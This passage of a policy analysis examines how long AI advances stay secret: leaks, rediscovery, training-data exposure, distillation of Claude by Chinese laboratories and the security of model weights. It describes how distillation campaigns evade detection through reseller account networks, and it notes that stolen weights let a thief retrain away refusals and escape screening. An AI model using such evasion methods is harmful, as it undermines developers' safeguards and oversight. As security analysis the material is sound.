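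AI systems used by a laboratory's own staff are a newer source of leaks. A coding assistant is most helpful when it can search all the laboratory's code and documents. But if it can read files that the person asking can't, it may accidentally reveal part of a restricted technique in its answer. An outsider who gets into an employee's account could also use the assistant to search for things that the employee couldn't open directly.

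The same problem arises if a developer trains a model on its own research notes, because the model might later repeat them to a customer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier companies are increasingly concerned about such risks. At level 2, they call for control over the use of insights as training data, and at level 4, for a ban on coding assistants that run on outside servers.

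An assistant with wide access can undo much of a company's compartmentalisation without anyone deciding to share anything. The company can limit the tool to its user's permissions, but the tool then has less information to draw on and is less useful.

### Working it out from the product

A rival can sometimes work out how a product was made by studying it, without a source inside the company. Even knowing that the product exists can help the rival decide what to try.

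The clearest example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's raw intermediate steps from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it announced that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. This told rivals that the approach worked, roughly what it involved, and that it was worth spending money on. About four months later, DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with a description of the method.

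The four months between o1 and R1 are only a rough measure of how long it takes to copy an idea. DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out, and outsiders can't tell how much it learned from o1, from its own experiments or from other sources. OpenAI had also had the idea for longer. Press reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems, and later reports connected it with OpenAI's work on reasoning. R1 appeared about 14 months after the first reports.

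A developer can therefore keep this kind of secret for longer by not releasing the product, but it then gives up the revenue. Few companies could go without that revenue for long in an industry that spends so heavily on chips, though a state-funded project could.

Outsiders can discover some other insights only in part. Response times and test results can give clues to a model's design, and researchers have extracted one component of OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface. Arnold cites a report describing an attack that reconstructs the design of a small model from its hardware's power consumption. That attack requires measurements near the machine, so it is more useful to a spy than to a customer. Gradient clipping, by contrast, would leave no obvious signs for customers to look for.

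Nuclear research in 1940 shows what can happen when outsiders don't learn that something works. *Situational Awareness* describes the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to stop his colleagues publishing research on fission. That autumn, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. This time the result stayed secret. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany had many other difficulties. But Fermi's secret was a single fact that could be stated in one sentence, and no product revealed it.

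### Two secrets from cryptography

A rival can also discover the same insight independently. It is hard to estimate how long this takes, because any list of past cases omits the secrets that nobody has revealed. Cryptography provides some evidence, because two of its most important secrets later became public along with the dates of their discovery.

One example is public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key safely. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal paper that this wasn't necessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis didn't know how to build such a system, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, based on the difficulty of working out which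 two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

Academic researchers in the United States knew nothing of GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the prime-number method in 1977. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997.

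The other secret is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the coded versions differ. Differences that turn up more often than they should give information about the key. IBM's designers knew about the technique by 1974, when they were working on the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA knew about it too. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in a 1994 article that the company had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in about 1990.

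| Insight | Known in secret | Found in the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Prime-number method | 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years |

The secret lasted 16 years even though the government published the cipher's full design in 1975, including the number tables that IBM had chosen to resist the attack. Academics noticed that the tables were unusual but couldn't work out the insight behind them, and many suspected that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness.

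The gaps in the table measure the time until someone published, so they are upper limits on how long the holders had the ideas to themselves. If Soviet codebreakers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980, they had no reason to announce it. Similarly, a developer with a secret technique may not know when a rival has found it independently, and could keep paying for strict security for years afterward.

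However, the sample leaves out secrets that their holders have never revealed and nobody else has rediscovered, so the longest-lived secrets are the most likely to be missing.

Conditions in AI resemble the public-key case more than the 16-year one. Few academics worked on breaking ciphers in the 1970s. Scher estimates that AI has thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to the frontier, many of them working on the same few problems with similar tools. With so many people looking, someone else is likely to find the same insight soon. The cost of experiments could slow them down. A mathematician could develop public-key cryptography with pencil and paper, but testing an idea about training may take a large cluster. That would help the country with more chips keep its secrets longer.

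### What a stolen idea lacks

Some important secrets can be explained in a short conversation, but the person who hears one may not be able to use it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known version of this argument in 1995, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and pass on by working together. They interviewed American bomb designers and argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judgement about which simplifications are safe and when to distrust a computer's result. If all the designers retired without training successors, their documents would not be enough, and later engineers would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

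The early history of nuclear weapons fits the argument. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet both countries took longer than the Manhattan Project, which had taken about three years. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale effort in 1945 to its first test, and Britain took almost six from its 1947 decision to build a bomb.

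But these countries also lacked reactors and plutonium, and much of the delay came from having to produce them. The equivalent in AI is compute, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough chips could still sell a stolen training recipe to someone who has them.

Tacit knowledge protects the American lead over most of the world much better than it protects the lead over China. Someone who already knows nearly everything else can learn a technique from a few sentences, which is why one trader can ruin another's advantage in an hour. Engineers at a Chinese laboratory that has trained near-frontier models could try a rumoured technique the same week. For a country with no such laboratory, even Ding's 2,000 pages might not be enough.

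Tacit knowledge also protects large insights better than small ones. Someone who knows how to train a network needs little more experience to use gradient clipping. A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines contains many choices whose reasons nobody wrote down, and if the code breaks on different chips, a thief has to work out those reasons alone. The quickest solution is to hire someone who built the pipeline.

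### A rough estimate of shelf life

A simple model shows how leaks and rediscovery combine. Suppose that k people know a secret and that each has the same small chance p of leaking it to the rival in any year. Suppose also that the rival would discover it independently at a steady rate r per year. If all of these events are independent, the average life of the secret is:

average life in years = 1 / (k × p + r)

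For illustration, let p be 0.1%, so that a typical person would leak the secret once in a thousand years. The table compares a group of 1,000 people, a low figure for the thousands in Aschenbrenner's description of current practice, with a group of 50 who need to know.

| People who know | Rival would take 3 years on average to rediscover it | Rival would take 1 year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 months | 6 months |
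| 50 | 31 months | 11 months |

Without rediscovery, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 would lengthen the secret's average life from one year to 20. With rediscovery, the same cut adds 22 months in the slower case and only five in the faster one. Strict security is therefore most worthwhile for insights that rivals are unlikely to find independently, such as techniques that show their value only in very large experiments. The effort would be mostly wasted on an idea that many people are already close to finding.

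Releasing a model can also shorten the life of a secret by showing rivals what to try. If a release cuts the average time to rediscovery from three years to four months, r rises from 0.33 to 3. Even a secret that only 50 people know would then last about four months on average, and the size of the group would make almost no difference.

p is a guess, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Leaks also aren't independent, since one intruder can take many secrets at once and one badly configured assistant can expose them to an entire company. A leak doesn't always end the advantage immediately, because a rival may need months to make a complicated technique work, though perhaps only a few days for a two-line trick.

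## Judging what can be hidden about training data

Training data ranges from web pages that anyone can read to practice tasks that only a few engineers have seen, so some of it is much easier to keep secret than the rest. A rival may not need the files, because distilling a commercially available model gives it part of what that model learned from them.

### Five kinds of data and who holds them

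Most pre-training text comes from the public web. FineWeb, a cleaned collection that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, and anyone can download it. A rival can therefore gather much the same raw material in a few months. A developer can still hide which pages it throws out and how often it repeats the others, but a good filtering method can leak like any other algorithmic insight.

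Developers also use licensed and scanned collections. The technical blogger addxorrol (2026) describes large collections of books that developers first pirated and later bought and scanned. In a copyright case against Anthropic, a judge found in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. At about 130,000 tokens per book, that would be roughly 0.9 trillion tokens, or 6% of FineWeb. The number is public only because authors sued, so lawsuits can reveal information that developers would rather keep secret. A foreign rival can buy or pirate the same books, and probably faces less legal risk from American authors.

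Expert-written answers show a model how a good doctor, lawyer or programmer would respond. These datasets are tiny by comparison. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 13,000 prompts in its first round of fine-tuning, and the company hired around 40 contractors for the project. Newer collections are larger and need more specialised writers, but they are still affordable. A rival that wanted 50,000 answers, each taking two hours from an expert charging $100 an hour, would pay $10 million. With 1,000 experts working 20 hours a week, the job would take five weeks. Knowing which questions to ask and how to grade the answers is harder.

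Practice tasks for reinforcement learning consist of a problem, somewhere to work on it (such as a copy of a software project) and a program that scores the result. Addxorrol attributes most of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. A useful task is one that the model has a small but real chance of solving. If that chance is p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

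1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task and gets 16 tries, it succeeds at least once 56% of the time, and the training algorithm can reinforce whatever worked. With a 0.01% chance, it almost never has a success to learn from. If it always succeeds, every attempt gets the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves. But tasks that are too easy for the leader's model may be just right for a follower's weaker model, so an old set can still be worth stealing.

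Finally, developers keep records of users' conversations. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. A rival can't buy a collection like that, but it can build one if it attracts enough users. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, seems able to do so. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers 48 hours after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand was close to the limit of what its chips could handle.

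| Kind of data | Main holders | Rough size | Outsiders who have seen it | Could a rival rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Everyone | Tens of trillions of tokens | Anyone | Yes, within months |
| Licensed and scanned works | Publishers, developers | Up to about a trillion tokens for books | Publishers, sometimes courts | Mostly, by buying or pirating |
| Expert-written answers | Developers, contracting firms | Thousands to millions of answers | The experts and their managers | Yes, for millions of dollars |
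| Scored practice tasks | Developers, specialist suppliers | Tens of thousands of tasks or more | Suppliers' staff | Yes, with skilled engineers |
| User conversations | The company running the service | Billions of messages a week for the largest | Each user sees only their own | Only with its own users |

The sizes for expert answers and practice tasks are rough, because developers seldom publish them.

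No published study appears to isolate how much of a national lead comes from data. The developer effect that Mertens and colleagues measured includes high-quality datasets along with everything else a company does well. Better algorithms can partly replace data. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that usable training data had nearly run out worldwide, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. He claimed that a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. If he is right, a competitor with twice as much text but without the optimiser would have no advantage.

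Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers that place a new general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training content. Under the official template, the summary covers the main datasets, the largest web domains, the use of customers' data and any synthetic data. But developers give sizes only in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. A rival could learn what kinds of material went into a model, but not enough to reproduce the dataset. A covert project that keeps its model off the EU market wouldn't have to publish anything.

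### Contractors

Developers buy much of their expert data from outside firms. Mercor, a three-year-old American company valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An intruder at Mercor might therefore learn about several competing laboratories at once.

Mercor confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces it to LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting software to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials. The code was removed within hours, but programmers download the library millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

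Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the attackers may also have obtained customers' datasets and information about customers' secret projects.

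It is hard to tell from the amount of data whether they did. A set of 50,000 answers of 1,000 words each takes up only about 300 megabytes, so four terabytes could hold the complete expert data of several laboratories, or it could be almost entirely video. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, as its spokesman confirmed in a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival laboratory obtained or used any of the material.

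OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an automatically generated summary, lists at least seven class actions and says the breach exposed contractors' biometric data and computer screenshots. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes their claims. A screenshot of an expert's work might show a rival laboratory the question, the answer and the grading instructions, so a company that monitors its contractors may be creating a second copy of the data it is supposed to protect.

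Data can also leak without hacking. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, then one of the largest data-labelling companies, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included prompts for improving xAI's chatbot and instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Such manuals may be more useful to a competitor than a sample of finished answers, because the competitor can learn from them what a developer thinks is wrong with its model and how it wants to fix it. The same month, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI. Google and OpenAI reportedly reduced their business with the company, presumably in part because they didn't want a competitor to own so much of a supplier that knew their plans.

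Even a careful contracting firm has to show the work to many people. If 10,000 experts each had a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a year, there would be about ten leaks annually. Most would reveal only a few tasks, since no single expert sees the whole collection. The central files would reveal much more, and the firm's staff can access them. A developer could move the work to an isolated site, but it would then have trouble hiring practising surgeons for a few hours a week.

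A rival may also be able to order similar data from the same suppliers. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that American companies are helping to supply training data for Chinese AI models. If that is right, even a developer that protects its files perfectly may be paying to train workers its rivals can hire.

### How distillation works

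All of these leaks involve somebody obtaining the data itself. In distillation, a model instead learns from a stronger, finished model. The stronger model is usually called the teacher and the one learning from it the student.

1. The laboratory chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands or millions of prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
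3. It discards bad answers. For software, it can run the repaired program and see whether it passes its tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. It tests the student, finds out where it is still weak, and collects more answers on those topics.

In the fourth step, the training algorithm tries to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the tokens in the saved answers:

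loss = −ln(probability that the student gave to the teacher's next token)

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's next token a 10% probability, and 0.1 if it gave it 90%. This is the same as ordinary training, except that a machine wrote the text the student learns from.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible next token. These contain much more information than the one token the teacher picked. A company can do this with its own models, but an outside customer normally sees only the finished text and needs more examples to teach a student the same thing.

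The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. A laboratory can therefore use distillation to replace two of the more closely held kinds of data, expert answers and practice tasks. Distillation is also much cheaper. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs five cents, whereas the human expert in the earlier example charged $200. The model's answer may be worse than the expert's, and the student will copy any mistakes that the filtering misses.

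### The campaigns that Anthropic described

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation by foreign competitors. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts.

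| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning |

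Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The Alibaba figures show why this is hard to spot. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. So Anthropic has to find patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing or thousands of nearly identical prompts.

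Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories in the February report with high confidence, using internet addresses and other technical records. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before the company released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

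Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic has the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it depended on American models. Its post gives detailed evidence that copying took place, but it doesn't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model or include replies from the three companies. Alibaba had no comment on the later accusation. The Chinese government has rejected similar claims in the past and attributes the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

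### How much ability distillation transfers

Published experiments suggest that distillation can transfer much of a model's ability if the student model is already good. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek describes fine-tuning Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model scored 47%.

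A student model can thus come close to its teacher on problems with clear answers, and imitation worked much better than an independent attempt with a model of the same size. But DeepSeek had the teacher's full reasoning, which American developers often hide from their customers. The paper also concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

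Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a clearer limit in an older experiment, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up its confident style and improved very little on tasks the answers didn't cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding answers. Today's base models are far stronger, so the gap between copy and original would probably be smaller now, but a copy still learns mainly what is in the answers it is trained on.

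MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so they could matter a lot for coding, even though one coding task can take many exchanges. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000 and would be more useful for a few narrow skills. If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, all 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a 20-trillion-token training set. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it can replace much of the expensive work that comes afterwards.

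A laboratory that relied entirely on distillation would also always trail the model it copied. If it spent 45 days collecting that model's answers and two months training and testing its own, it would release its model about three and a half months after the original, and a better one might be out by then. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, which is twice as long, so distillation could help to keep a lead short.

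### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which it promised to publish. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 on several benchmarks, but not as well as Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes him describing an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

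Kratsios presented no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury didn't explain what he meant. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an analysis showing that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests that text from Claude reached K3's training data, but it doesn't show how. People post many conversations with Claude on the web, and a model trained on those pages could also identify itself as Claude.

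Huang had already denied that K3 was a copy and credited new designs developed at Moonshot. Another employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic remark that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian's timeline omits access to Fable before 1 July. Kundu reports that Anthropic had disabled public access to the model in June, after the Commerce Department restricted it, so some people must have been able to use it earlier. A few extra weeks would still be far too short to train a model of this size from scratch, but they might be enough for a final round of post-training on Fable's answers. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models over a much longer period, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

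Independent researchers mostly doubted that distillation could explain K3. Dir.bg's *Дистилацията на AI модели не обяснява успеха на китайския Kimi K3* cites two of them. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, said two weeks was not enough time to generate the data, train the model and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which takes enormous amounts of compute. Dean Ball of OpenAI also accepted that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. His view is somewhat more credible because he works for a competitor and was at the time criticising Moonshot for releasing the weights.

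Claude's answers most likely contributed something to K3, but less than Moonshot's own engineering did. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much each contributed.

In an opinion piece for CEPA, a foreign-policy research institute, Elly Rostoum describes three positions in the policy argument that followed the accusation. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposed the ban but wanted to curb industrial-scale copying and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter against restricting open weights, and OpenAI joined them days later. The signatories wanted the law to distinguish distillation, which every major laboratory uses, from unlawful misappropriation.

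The line between legitimate distillation and theft is hard to draw. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate way to make smaller versions of one's own models, and Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models for Grok. Several experts argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, so copying it may break a contract without being theft of intellectual property. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, says the question of who owns the data in AI systems is fraught, and it is awkward for developers that trained on other people's books to complain about distillation.

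By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Later that month, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on preventing distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which Zhou says makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, but customers still receive the finished answers and can train on those.

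## Judging whether model weights can be held

Unlike distillation, copying the weight file gives a rival the complete model. But the file is far larger than most secrets, and its size gives the owner a defense that doesn't work for ideas.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to send a file over a network depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 / bits per second

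A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, or about 93 days at one megabit a second.

| What someone copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page description of an idea | 3 kilobytes | Instant | 0.02 seconds |
| Training pipeline of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 0.02 seconds | 16 seconds |
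| GPT-3, at two bytes per weight | 350 gigabytes | 47 minutes | 32 days |
| Model with one trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Kimi K3, at one byte per weight | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 259 days |

Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit a second would give an owner three months to notice someone copying the terabyte file, but it would not protect the one-page description.

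The limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because text is compact. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, sends only 0.16 megabits a second. But developers sometimes have good reasons to send very large files, for example to install a new model at another data centre, so the limit needs exceptions and somebody has to control them.

Weights are also easier to protect than ideas because people can use a model without having the file, whereas an engineer must know a training trick to put it into the code. Researchers can question or test the model through a program that returns only its answers, so a developer can keep the file on a few guarded servers while thousands of employees work with the model.

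Keeping the number of copies small gets harder once the model has customers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving users at the end of 2025. If these had all been H100s running one model of this size, they would have held more than 50,000 working copies. The actual number was probably far lower, since the company runs several models and can spread each copy over more chips, but a popular model clearly exists in many copies.

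### What RAND recommended

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the founding study of the subject, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would buy almost 16 trillion tokens of output, slightly more text than FineWeb contains.

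RAND also thought weights were more practical to protect than a model's design, which more people need to know and an engineer can remember. Its recommendations follow the five security levels. At level 2, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. At level 3, even authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, the hardware limits how fast data can leave. At level 5, the weights are on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

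A developer that sells access to its model will find it hard to isolate the weights completely, because customers expect answers over the internet at any hour. RAND therefore makes an exception for weights in production and says that protecting them at level 5 needs more research and development. A state project without customers could isolate its model from the start. Even so, RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

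The experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing traffic, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others considered ineffective and very disruptive. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Public evidence can't settle these disagreements, because outsiders can't distinguish a successful defence from a theft nobody noticed.

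There was overwhelming agreement on confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so even the data centre's operator shouldn't be able to read them. The technique was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

Securing a central file also disrupts daily work less than policing what researchers say to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

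### The protection reached by 2026

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter measures that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. They included limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic said use the size of the weights as a security advantage. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected copying very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low.

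Anthropic designed its protection of model weights to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's latest assessment. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. It says that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. Its statement about competitors is an informed judgement, because it can't inspect their security, but it has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

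The report lists ten security controls, including the traffic limits and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions may be sensible, but outsiders can't judge how well the controls work without the missing caveats.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Outsiders can't easily verify its accusation against Anthropic, but the argument applies to any laboratory that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do.

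The third reason is that other ways of copying a model are closing. CyberScoop reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of distilling its models, with the largest campaign peaking at nearly three million exchanges a day. As countermeasures make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

A company may not be able to protect its model weights by itself. When Anthropic explained the latest version of its safety policy, it wrote that some safeguards it had once planned for more capable models would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. Its example was preventing states from misusing a model, but RAND said much the same about protecting weights at the highest security level.

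### Confirmed losses

The best-known loss of weights began in February 2023, when Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a Mistral model. RAND says that at least one of these incidents, and arguably both, involved one of the most capable models of its time.

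Each developer had given the file to outsiders, one of whom passed it on, so nobody had to break in. A government that supplied a secret model to its allies or contractors would run the same risk.

More recent incidents have involved access to models, not the loss of weights. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody accessed the weights. The distinction matters because an owner can cancel a key but can't recall copied weights.

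As of December 2026, no government, developer or independent investigator has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The public American accusations against China concern other things, such as distillation, chip smuggling and trade secret theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The owner may not notice a copy, and a company or government that does notice may keep quiet. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that some state has stolen frontier weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The absence of a public case should then lower the first estimate only slightly:

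0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

Better reporting rules would make the public record more informative. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But even under a strict rule, developers can report only the thefts they detect.

### What a thief can do with the file

A thief with enough chips can use the model almost immediately. One copy of the terabyte model needs about 16 H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about 6,000 copies. China's estimated stock of 1.78 million is more than enough for an intelligence service to use a stolen model. Offering the model to hundreds of millions of people would take far more chips than an intelligence service would need. If the owner had built the model for Google's or Amazon's chips, the thief's engineers might need some time to adapt it.

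The thief would escape most of the owner's safeguards. Developers of closed models screen requests and answers with separate programs, which don't come with the weights. Training can also teach the model itself to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on models that anyone can download "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

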